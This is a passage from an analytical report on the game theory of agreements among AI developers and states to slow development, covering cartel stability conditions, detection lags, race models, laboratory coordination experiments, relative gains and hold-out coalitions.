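Even when no court enforces an agreement, competitors sometimes keep it because they will deal with each other again. A developer that breaks an agreement to slow down gains for a while, but then the others notice and speed up too. It will keep the agreement if the harm it would suffer from the resulting race outweighs the early gain.

Economists who studied secret price-fixing between companies worked out the conditions under which a group can keep an agreement. In their standard calculation, an agreement is harder to keep when the group is larger and when breaches take longer to detect. Only part of that calculation applies to AI developers.

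### When breaking an agreement pays

Suppose *n* identical firms have agreed to charge a high price. Together they earn a profit of *M* each month, and each receives *M*/*n*. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes all the customers and earns all of *M*. At the end of the month the others find out and start an endless price war in which nobody makes a profit. Game theorists call this threat of permanent retaliation for a single breach a *grim trigger*.

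What the firm does depends on how much it values the future. Its *discount factor*, δ, is what a profit of 1 next month is worth to it today. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the market will not exist next month. Keeping the agreement is worth

*M*/*n* + δ*M*/*n* + δ²*M*/*n* + … = *M*/[*n*(1 − δ)],

while cheating is worth *M*, once. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

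δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

δ has to be at least 0.50 with two firms and at least 0.80 with five. The minimum rises because a firm that cheats wins the same *M* in a group of any size, but gives up a smaller share in a larger group.

The other firms may need longer than a month to notice. The *detection lag* is the time between a breach and the moment others learn of it. If it lasts *L* months, a cheat collects *M* for *L* months, which is worth *M*(1 − δ^*L*)/(1 − δ). The condition then becomes

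δ ≥ (1 − 1/*n*)^(1/*L*).

The table gives the lowest δ at which firms keep the agreement. The last column gives the longest detection lag at which they still keep it if δ is 0.95. A δ of 0.95 could reflect, for example, a 5% chance each month that the contest ends for good.

| Firms | Lowest δ, lag of 1 month | Lowest δ, lag of 4 months | Longest lag at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 13.5 months |
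| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 7.9 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.4 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 2.1 months |

Two firms could keep the agreement even if a breach went undetected for more than a year, while ten would have to detect it within about two months. Fast detection can make up for having more firms. Five firms that learn of a breach within a month need less patience (0.80) than two firms that take four months (0.84).

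The effect of group size also depends on how much a cheat can take from the others. In some markets firms compete by choosing how much to produce, so a cheat can sell more but cannot take every customer. With a straight-line demand curve, no production costs and a lag of one month, the lowest δ then rises much more gently, from 0.53 for two firms to 0.64 for five.

### Where AI development differs from price-fixing

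Price-fixers divide a fixed profit, so in a larger group each has less to lose if the agreement breaks down. Safety is not divided this way, because a developer that avoids a catastrophe benefits just as much if nine others avoid it too.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, a developer gets 3 if everyone is careful, 4 if it alone rushes and 2 if everyone rushes. Under a grim trigger, being careful is worth 3/(1 − δ) and rushing is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so developers keep the agreement if δ is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. If the payoffs stayed the same, this threshold would be the same for ten developers as for two. The number of developers therefore matters only through its effect on the payoffs, which can make the agreement easier or harder to keep. In Gan's race model, for example, an extra lab increases the temptation to break a common rule, but it also increases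 the damage from a race, which gives labs more reason to keep the rule.

In a price war, a firm that cheated last month has some extra money but no advantage in this month's market. But a developer that races in secret for six months still has the better model when the others find out, and it can use that model to stay ahead. If it has already won by then, the others can no longer punish it. An agreement on AI may therefore be weakest when developers think the decisive step is close. If they all know which month will be the last, everyone expects cheating in that month because nobody can punish it afterwards. Nobody then has anything to lose by cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month.

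Retaliation is also harder to target in a large group. If one of two developers cheats, the other can respond by racing, which hurts only the cheat (apart from the added danger). In a group of five, racing would also hurt the three other developers that kept their word. The developers that kept their word may prefer to overlook a small breach, and one that expects this will be more willing to cheat. A penalty aimed only at the cheat, such as cutting off its chip supply, would avoid this problem, but someone has to be able to impose it.

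### Why probabilities of compliance do not multiply

Parties to an agreement accept limits because others accept them too, so their decisions are not independent. A simpler argument against large groups rests on the assumption that they are. If each party independently had a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them kept it would be 0.9² = 81% for two parties and 0.9⁸ = 43% for eight.

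In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

These are the preferences of the assurance game, in which a developer does best when everyone is careful. Suppose that one developer rushing is enough to spoil the benefit of everyone else's care. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer then prefers to be careful only if it sees at least a 50% chance that all the others will be. If it has one rival that is 90% likely to comply, it chooses to be careful. If it has seven such rivals, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9⁷ = 48%, so it rushes. The others reason in the same way and the agreement collapses. The real probability that all eight comply is therefore close to zero,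 far below the 43% implied by 90% reliability.

The estimated chance that the agreement holds can also be far too low. If the eight developers can see that everyone is complying, none has a reason to leave, and the agreement will almost certainly hold. Developers in larger groups do need more confidence in each rival. For a developer to stay careful, each of its rivals has to be at least 50% reliable in a group of two, 84% in a group of five and 91% in a group of eight. But larger groups tend to hold or fail as a whole, and a small change in confidence can determine whether they hold.

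Shared causes have a similar effect. If the main threat to an agreement is a single event that would break it for everyone, such as a war, and that event has a 10% chance of happening, the agreement has a 90% chance of surviving whether it has two members or eight.

### A shared disaster and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) is the most direct study of how competing AI developers might keep to a slower pace. It models two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may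 grow as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

In this model, pacing means that both firms move at speed *g*, exactly as fast as safety allows. Whether they do so depends on how dangerous racing is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a firm's own full-speed progress increases its profit at a rate of 50% a year, while a rival's full-speed progress reduces that profit at a rate of 45% a year. Suppose also that safety research advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard is the same anywhere above the threshold.

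If both firms race, their profits grow at 5% a year (50% − 45%). If both pace, profits grow at half that rate, so pacing lowers each firm's growth by 2.5 percentage points a year. When the hazard is below 2.5% a year, both firms do better racing than pacing permanently. Either can get at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so no promise to pace forever will hold.

A firm loses more if it slows down alone. If a firm with a small lead drops to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing, it gives up half of its 50% annual growth, or 25 points, so slowing down is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 25% a year. Above that level, a leader would slow down even if its rival never did, so racing is no longer an equilibrium, though pacing still is.

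Between 2.5% and 25%, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Both firms would clearly prefer to pace together, except near the boundaries, where the difference can be small, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with other numbers in which a firm slightly ahead tries slowing down against a rival that always races. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, because it loses its lead in return for a short period of safety.

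Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less by staying within the threshold. In the invented example, if safety advanced at 90% of full speed, racing would be the only option when the hazard was below 0.5% a year, and pacing would be the only option when it was above 5%. More patient firms are more willing to pace when the hazard grows with distance, because the worst of a race comes later.

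Fudenberg and Koh also tested the grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one speeds up and then race forever. If the hazard is low enough to make racing a credible threat, the grim trigger keeps both firms pacing whenever they prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race. They don't need the extra patience that price-fixers need, because each firm sees the other's speed at once and a firm that cheats gains nothing before the other responds. Similarly, in the price-fixing formula, the lowest δ falls to zero for a group of any size as the detection lag approaches zero.

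All of this assumes the two firms agree on how dangerous racing is. If one estimates the hazard at 1% a year and the other at 10%, the first will race despite any promise to slow down, and the second will be right not to trust it. The model also has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether three or ten would find pacing harder.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies can't immediately see how fast their rivals are moving, because they use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time before release. It brings in profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when it is released. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race unseen during the delay. Its rival then races too, but the first firm keeps the lead it has built.

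They show that for a moderate hazard, pacing can survive only if the delay is no longer than a certain limit. Their formula gives the following limits for the invented example.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which firms keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.5% a year or less | none |
| 3% a year | 3.5 months |
| 5% a year | 16 months |
| 10% a year | 3.8 years |
| 25% a year or more | any |

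The less dangerous a race appears to the developers, the sooner they must be able to detect a breach for the agreement to hold. But developers that see little danger are also the least likely to let others inspect their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help detect breaches sooner.

Shorter delays make pacing possible but don't guarantee it. In this version of the model, racing together remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so two firms that can see everything may still race because each expects the other to.

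### Trust and the speed of news

*Racing to Ruin*, the companion paper from July, addresses a slightly different question. In its model, firms develop at full speed until they stop permanently, so each firm decides only when to stop. When one firm stops, its rival finds out after a random delay.

Suppose the technology has become so dangerous that a firm would stop developing it if all its rivals had stopped. If every firm can immediately see what the others are doing, the last firm still running will stop. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first firm. Fudenberg and Koh note that this reasoning works for any number of firms. A large group could therefore stop as surely as a pair, if observation were perfect and every firm knew the others were rational. The argument also requires stopping to be permanent, because a firm that could start again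 might threaten to do so.

When news travels slowly, a firm that stops first makes no progress while its unaware rival continues to advance and add to the danger. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain. In the paper's numerical example, the threshold is an average delay of 15 periods. That limit is generous, but the example assumes extreme danger, with a 63% chance of disaster in each period of racing.

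Doubts about the rival do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. If the chance that a rival is rational is too low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Faster news then has a surprising effect. Take the same example and an 8% chance that the rival is rational:

- With an average delay of more than about 2.3 periods, rational firms can agree to stop on the same date.
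- Between 2.3 and 0.56 periods, that agreement fails. News is now fast enough for each firm to prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither does.
- Below 0.56 periods, a rational firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems set to race on, because a rational rival will follow quickly.

Moderately better monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement that would have survived under worse monitoring. This finding comes from a simplified model in which firms cannot talk or restart, and it is probably sensitive to both assumptions. It suggests that developers should agree on who stops first, or include a way for everyone to confirm at the same moment.

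The paper models only two firms, but the number of firms would seem to matter more for trust than for any other part of the model. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all are willing is 50% with one rival and about 6% with four.

### Two, three and more participants in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the number of players while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible with historical cases. The experiments closest to the price-fixing model use *Cournot markets*, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price for all. Participants earn the most as a group if they all limit production, but each can earn more by producing more than its share.

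Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, compared markets of two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. They found some collusion with two firms, while output with three tended to settle at the Nash equilibrium. Markets with four or five firms never colluded and typically produced at or above that level, even though they had more to gain from restricting output. With linear demand, the Nash output exceeds the output that maximizes the firms' combined profit by a third when there are two firms and by two thirds when there are five.

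Other experiments have also found more collusion when there are fewer firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists a 2015 replication by Roux and Thöni, and a 2018 study by Fonseca and colleagues in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Participants in these comparisons could not communicate. In 2014, Waichman and colleagues also found more collusion between two firms than among three without communication, but the difference was not statistically significant when the participants were managers.

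In a Cournot market, a firm that cheats on an agreement always gains in the short run. Large groups can also fail to coordinate when nobody has a reason to cheat. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studies a game in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest choice in the group. In the version used in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006), every player earns $0.90 if all choose 7. A player who chooses 7 loses $0.30 if anyone else chooses 1, while a player who chooses 1 earns $0.30 whatever the others do.

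This is an assurance game with more than two options. If a player is choosing between 1 and 7, the two extremes, 7 is the better choice when the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. In a group of 15, that requires each of the other 14 players to have a more than 95% chance of choosing 7.

In the original experiment, 12 of the 14 pairs reached the best outcome. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Weber collected results from several studies of the same kind of game, and the table shows the groups' results in the fifth round.

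| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 (best) | Lowest choice was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Success drops by far the most when a group grows from two players to three. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty. Players may see that 7 is best for everyone, but they cannot be sure the others will choose it, and one nervous player is enough to lower the result for the whole group.

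Weber got around this by starting with pairs of students and adding others over 22 rounds until 12 were playing. When newcomers had seen the results of earlier rounds, several groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group that started with 12 members managed this, nor did any whose newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results. An AI agreement could likewise begin with two or three developers and admit others once it had a track record. But Weber's students simply received a fixed payment while they waited to join, whereas a developer outside an agreement can use the time to catch up.

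Larger groups do not cause such damage when members' efforts add up. In a *public goods* experiment, each participant divides tokens between a private account, which pays only its owner, and a group account, which pays everyone. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) ran such experiments with very large groups in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best outcome than groups of 4 and 10 when each token in the group account paid every member 0.3. When it paid 0.75, group size made no significant difference.

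When each member receives 0.3 for every token contributed, the contributor loses 0.7 per token in a group of any size, but the group receives 1.2 in total if it has 4 members and 30 if it has 100. Participants may have given more in larger groups because each token did more good. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) reported earlier experiments in which larger groups did worse when each person's own return from a contribution shrank as the group grew.

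The race models differ on which of these cases describes AI. In the main version of Gan's model, a lab's own benefit from waiting shrinks as more labs join, as in the experiments where larger groups did worse. In Polborn's model, a developer's care protects it equally in a group of any size. Which case applies also depends on the kind of agreement. Sharing accident reports resembles the public goods game, because reports from ten developers are useful even if an eleventh shares none. Agreeing to slow down is closer to the minimum-effort game if one developer that races can ruin everyone or force the rest to follow. In experiments with that game, coordination fell most when groups grew from two participants to three.

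### An experiment on an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave 338 participants a task that looks more like AI development. Participants played in pairs and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the risk of a setback if the player won or tied the race. This risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

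The researchers found no significant difference in how careful players were when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although they had predicted more care at the higher risk. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. When the researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, the strongest was that players copied their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% to 90% higher after a rival's unsafe move, other things equal.

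The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, players were less likely to turn unsafe if they were ahead and more likely to if they were behind. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players that had made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect was slightly reversed. The experiment also had no shared disaster, which gives AI developers a common interest in restraint, because a setback hit only the player that had taken the risk. The copying still deserves attention because we would expect it if compliance depends on what others do.

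In the experiment each player had one rival, but companies often compete with several others, and some have far more rivals than the rest. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated populations of 100 to 1,024 developers that face disaster when they ignore safety. Unsafe development was much less common when a few developers had many rivals and most had few than when everyone competed with everyone. The frontier has only a handful of companies, almost all in direct competition, so it looks more like the second, less safe case.

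### From students to companies and states

Most participants in such experiments are students playing for small sums, and a company with billions at stake may behave differently. Firms employ people to predict what rivals will do, which should make them less prone to simple confusion. The weaker result for managers in the experiments by Waichman and colleagues slightly suggests that experience matters, but a single non-significant difference is thin evidence. The laboratory results are most useful for showing how a group can fail and the direction of the effect of group size, and their percentages should not be read as forecasts for AI.

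The ban on talking probably makes laboratory groups of three or more do worse than real groups would. Developers and governments can discuss an agreement, sign it in public and explain an action that looks like a breach. Weber cites experiments in which communication helped small groups, but others in which large groups struggled even when they could communicate. A handful of frontier developers would count as a small or medium-sized group by these standards, so they might do considerably better than the groups of four to six in the market and effort experiments, which could not talk.

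Other differences make cooperation easier in the laboratory than among AI developers. A student who loses a round starts the next one level with everyone else, while a developer that trusted the wrong rival may never catch up. States also change leaders, so a government may doubt that its counterpart's promise will outlast the next election or succession, which lowers δ for both sides. The market and effort experiments gave every member of a group the same payoffs, with one outcome that was plainly best for all. AI developers differ in how far ahead they are and in how dangerous they think racing is, so they first have to settle whose idea of a fair limit to adopt.

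## Bargaining over terms between two rivals and among many

Developers that want a common limit still have to agree on what it should be. Leading developers will usually want different terms from those that are behind, and a developer that benefits from its rivals' restraint may prefer not to join. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether two powers or several handle such conflicts better, although most of them were trying to explain war.

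### The dispute over two powers and several

Kenneth Waltz defended bipolarity in a 1964 article and in his book *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, a restatement written late in the Cold War, he explains that when there are only two great powers, each knows who threatens it and cannot leave the response to anyone else. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain could treat Czechoslovakia as a faraway country that did not concern Britain, but in 1950 any Soviet gain looked like an American loss, so Harry Truman could not dismiss Korea in the same way.

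When there are several powers, it is less clear which of them should respond to aggression. An aggressor may hope that its opponents will not unite, as German leaders did before both world wars. Allies of similar strength can also draw each other into a war. Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary in 1914 because it could not risk losing its ally, whereas the United States depended less on Britain and France and could oppose them over Suez in 1956.

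Waltz concludes that the main danger is miscalculation among several powers and overreaction between two. He considers overreaction the lesser evil, since at worst it leads to unnecessary spending on arms and perhaps some limited wars.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, took the opposite view. They expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards many. One reason was that *n* powers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for two powers, 10 for five and 28 for eight. With more pairs, an opponent on one issue is more likely to be a partner on another, so lasting hostility is less likely to develop. The other reason was that arms races would escalate less, because each power would have less attention to give any one rival. A power that divides its attention equally among its rivals gives each a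 share of 1/(*n* − 1), which is all of it with one rival and a quarter with four.

Wayman argued in *Bipolarity and War* that the two sides of the debate were partly describing different things. Capability may be concentrated in two states or spread among several, and friendships between states may fall into two hostile camps or cut across them. Europe in the Second World War had several major powers but only two camps. By the early 1970s it had two dominant powers, and ties between the camps had grown.

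Wayman compared these patterns with data on wars between 1816 and 1965. In both centuries, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. War was more likely in the twentieth century when alliances formed two camps, but he did not find this in the nineteenth. These are correlations from a small number of great-power wars, so they support his distinction better than they support any precise estimate.

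### From war to agreements

Some of these arguments barely apply to agreements on AI. Nuclear weapons kept the superpowers cautious because each could still strike back after an attack, but a lead in AI does not assure a rival that it could do the same. Companies also have no close equivalent to alliances that drag their members into war.

Dividing attention among many rivals may make an arms race less intense, but it also makes broken promises harder to notice. The larger groups in the price-fixing example needed to detect breaches faster, yet each member had less attention to spare for each rival. Members can get around this by paying one inspector to watch everyone.

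Waltz's ranking of the two dangers may also need to be reversed for AI. Building unnecessary missiles mostly wastes money if they are never fired. If two states overreact to each other's AI projects, both speed up, and in the race models speed causes the catastrophe. The close attention that helps two rivals notice a breach could also make them quick to see one where there is none.

His remarks on cooperation among several powers apply more directly. Roughly equal partners have to find a common denominator, and he warns that it may be the lowest one. Suppose a rule on testing periods needs every developer's consent, and the longest period each would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 months. The longest period they would all accept then averages 12/(*n* + 1) months for *n* developers, which is four months with two developers, two months with five and just over one month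 with ten.

Cross-cutting ties, in which some states are on good terms with both rivals, would probably help an AI agreement. Wayman describes how such states can offer a neutral meeting place, propose compromises that neither rival could accept from the other, or arbitrate. They do not need advanced AI of their own to do this, so frontier AI capability could remain concentrated in two states while many others helped them negotiate.

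### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

States may refuse an agreement that benefits them because it benefits a rival more. The rival may later use the difference as military or bargaining power. Political scientists use the term *relative gains* for benefits measured against those of a rival. The concept is central to Joseph Grieco's 1988 article *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, which argued that other theorists had underestimated how much the absence of a world government discourages cooperation.

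Grieco's formula for a state's satisfaction, as given in Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between them.

Even a fairly small *k* can change the game between two rivals. In the assurance game at the start of the report, mutual care gives each developer 4, while a developer that rushes alone gets 3 and leaves its rival with 1. The formula leaves mutual care at 4 because the gains are equal, but raises the value of rushing alone to 3 + 2*k*. If *k* is above one half, rushing alone becomes the better choice, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma even though the absolute payoffs have not changed.

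In 1991 Duncan Snidal argued that such concerns matter most between two states and usually weaken as the number of states grows. Suppose an agreement gives one state a gain of 6 and every other state a gain of 4, and that *k* is 3. The table shows the agreement's value to a state that gains 4 if it compares itself with the average of the others, and if it compares itself only with the state that gains the most.

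| States in the agreement | Compared with the average | Compared with the biggest winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | −2 |

With two states, the one that gains less refuses the agreement. Adding a third state is enough to make the agreement acceptable under the first comparison, because the gap with each rival then makes up only half of the average. Under the second comparison, the number of states makes no difference.

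A third state can also make the first two more eager to cooperate. If the states gaining 4 and 6 make a deal without the third, which gains nothing, the state gaining 4 values the deal at 7 because it pulls ahead of the excluded state. The excluded state values the deal at −15, so it has a strong reason to join or prevent it.

Other scholars have challenged Snidal's result. In a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realists' argument. *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher 2003) contends that the result depends on two inaccurate assumptions and questions whether states compare absolute amounts. A gap of a given size may worry a small state more than a large one. If the states in the example divide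 a fixed total of power, and each judges a gap relative to its own size, the agreement is worth −0.5 with three states and 0.25 with five. Adding states still raises the agreement's value, but by much less than in the table.

For AI, governments seem more likely to compare their gains with those of the biggest winner. The United States is unlikely to accept a large Chinese gain just because Canada and Japan gained little. Adding signatories without frontier AI would therefore do little to reduce concern about relative gains, but adding poles of similar strength might. Even then, the temptation to cheat might not weaken, because a developer that rushes while all the others are careful gets ahead of everyone at once. In the assurance game, *k* therefore still only has to exceed one half, however many rivals the developer has.

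Robert Powell responded to the dispute by arguing that states do not value relative gains for their own sake. A rival's larger gain matters if the rival can later use it against them, which depends on how many resources fighting would use up. Suppose an agreement gives state A 4 and state B 6, and B's advantage raises its chance of winning a conflict from 50% to 70%. The winner takes 20 from the loser, and fighting uses up some of each side's resources. Before subtracting those resources, B expects to gain 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 by attacking. If fighting uses up 5 on each side, B will attack and A can expect to end up with 4 − 8 − 5 = −9, so A refuses the agreement. If it uses up 10, B will not attack and A can safely accept. Grieco considered this model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to care about gaps in gains.

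Applied to AI, Powell's point makes the dispute about what a lead would allow its owner to do. Many arguments for racing assume that the first state to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate all others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning would bring complete domination, and point out that if it didn't, losing would be much less terrible, because other states could resist together and catch up. If leaders believed this, they would have less reason to reject an agreement that let a rival gain a little more than they did.

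### Outsiders that profit from others' restraint

A larger group has a different problem, because some developers may be *hold-outs*, actors that stay outside an agreement and benefit from the restraint of those inside. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to provide something that would benefit all their members, because each member receives only a small part of the benefit of its own contribution and can enjoy what the others provide.

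The economist Thomas Schelling asked how many members a group needs before they gain from restraint even if everyone else carries on as before. Suppose there are ten developers, and each one that slows down gives every developer, including itself, a safety benefit of 1 but gives up 2.5. If two slow down, each receives 2, for a net loss of 0.5. If three do, each receives 3, for a net gain of 0.5, so the minimum coalition has three members.

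In this example, the coalition also stops growing at three. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would abandon restraint and nobody would gain anything. If a fourth joined, each member would gain 1.5, but any one of them could gain 3 by leaving while the other three continued to show restraint. The table shows what happens when members have to give up more to show restraint.

| Cost of restraint | Stable coalition | Gain per member | Gain per hold-out | Gain for each if all ten joined |
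|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 1.5 |

The coalition is large only when cooperation achieves little. If developers lose little by slowing down and full cooperation would bring a large gain, three of the ten are enough to make slowing down worthwhile, and the other seven stay outside. If developers lose a lot by slowing down, nine have to join before any of them gains, but even an agreement among all ten would not improve matters much.

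The economist Scott Barrett reached similar conclusions about environmental treaties in 1994. Usually no international court can force a state to join a treaty or comply with it, so these treaties have to be *self-enforcing*, which means that each member does better by staying in. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett proved a version of Olson's claim that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough, but agreement among about 200 holds only when the gains from cooperation are small.

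Two developers avoid the problem of hold-outs if neither gains from slowing down alone, because each knows that its own departure would end the agreement. Larger groups can create the same situation with a clause that delays the limits until every important developer has signed. No developer can then gain by staying out while the rest slow down, but each can demand concessions for its signature. A developer in a group of ten could face such demands from nine rivals, rather than from one in a group of two.

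The example also assumes that each developer's restraint makes everyone somewhat safer. If one careless developer can cause a disaster for all, as in Polborn's race model, a developer that refuses to join an agreement is still in danger, so it has less reason to refuse. But the others gain nothing from an agreement without it.

### How long a core group can wait

In Barrett's setting, a country that does not cut pollution saves money while others bear the cost. An AI developer outside an agreement also catches up with the members, so a core group may be able to slow down only for a limited time.

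Suppose the core leads by *L* months of full-speed progress, then slows to a fraction *s* of full speed while an outsider moves at a fraction *r*. The lead disappears after *L*/(*r* − *s*) months. By then, the core has gained *L*(1 − *s*)/(*r* − *s*) months for safety work compared with developing at full speed.

One example is a core of all the American frontier companies and a Chinese outsider seven months behind, the average lag Epoch AI found between the two countries.

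| Core's speed | Outsider's speed | Lead disappears after | Time gained for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | 14 months | 7 months |
| Zero | Full | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| Zero | Three quarters | 9.3 months | 9.3 months |

If the outsider keeps going at full speed, the core can gain no more time than its existing lead, whether it slows down or stops, as Amodei argued about democracies and China. If the outsider also slows down because it has less to copy, the core gains more time. If the outsider moves at three quarters of full speed in either case, the core gains more time by slowing to half speed than by stopping. That comparison may understate the time gained by stopping, however, since the outsider would have even less to copy if the core made no progress at all.

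How long a core can slow down without losing its lead depends on how far behind the nearest outsider is. If two companies slow to half speed while a third, two months behind, continues at full speed, the third catches up in four months. To slow down for longer, the two need the third to join, and it knows this. Once it joins, the fourth company becomes the nearest outsider. When the frontier is crowded, a core has to keep growing until there is a wide gap behind its last member. An agreement is therefore easier to start when two companies are far ahead than when ten are close together.

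A core can also threaten to return to full speed if an outsider gets too close, which limits what the outsider can gain by staying out. If an outsider is seven months behind and expects the core to speed up again once its lead shrinks to three months, it can expect to gain only four months. But it may still prefer that gain to an agreement that keeps it seven months behind permanently.

### Different terms for a leader and a laggard

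Two rules that are about equally safe can have very different effects on who is ahead. Suppose one developer has reached level 100 on some measure of capability and another has reached 90, and both normally advance by 20 a year. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the two are at 110 and 100 after a year, and the leader has kept its advantage. If a rule instead sets a ceiling of 110 but no speed limit, the leader reaches it after six months and the laggard after a year, so the gap disappears. The most capable model is at 110 after a year under either rule, but the leader will prefer the speed limit and the laggard the ceiling.

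Such a disagreement can delay an agreement that both sides want. Suppose each developer gets 6 a month under the rule it prefers, 4 under the other rule and 2 while there is no agreement. A developer that waits a month before giving in loses 2, but if its rival gives in during that month, it gains an extra 2 a month from then on. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the rival gives in is above (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the monthly discount factor, as in the price-fixing example. This threshold is 25% when δ is 0.80 and just over 5% when δ is 0.95. More patient developers can therefore take longer to reach an agreement, even though patience helps them keep it.

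More participants mean more disputes of this kind. Two developers can often bargain over a single number, such as the height of a ceiling, but five at different levels may each favour a different rule, and a concession that satisfies the developer in last place may alienate the one in second. But if one of only two rivals refuses to agree, nobody else can outvote or replace it, whereas a larger group can sometimes go ahead without a member that is far enough behind.

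### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to accept second place by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops its own research. It compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear energy.

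In the model, two states build up units of ordinary AI knowledge. A state that does research loses 1 unit of payoff per period. Its research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. The race ends when one state, at an unknown level of knowledge, makes a breakthrough ("transformative AI"). The winner then receives a permanent benefit and the loser suffers a permanent loss. The states divide the benefit of knowledge they share, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of anything only it knows.

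Under the bargain, the leader hands over one unit of its older knowledge each time it makes a new discovery, so the gap stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing or to whatever they would have done without the deal. In one of the draft's numerical examples, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. A leader with 12 units facing a laggard with 10 receives 6.3 per period, and the laggard receives 4.5. If the leader discovers a thirteenth unit, it receives 6.75 if it shares an older one and 7.2 if it does not. Sharing lowers its payoff by 0.45 per period, but in exchange it no longer has to worry about losing the race or about failures caused by the laggard's research.

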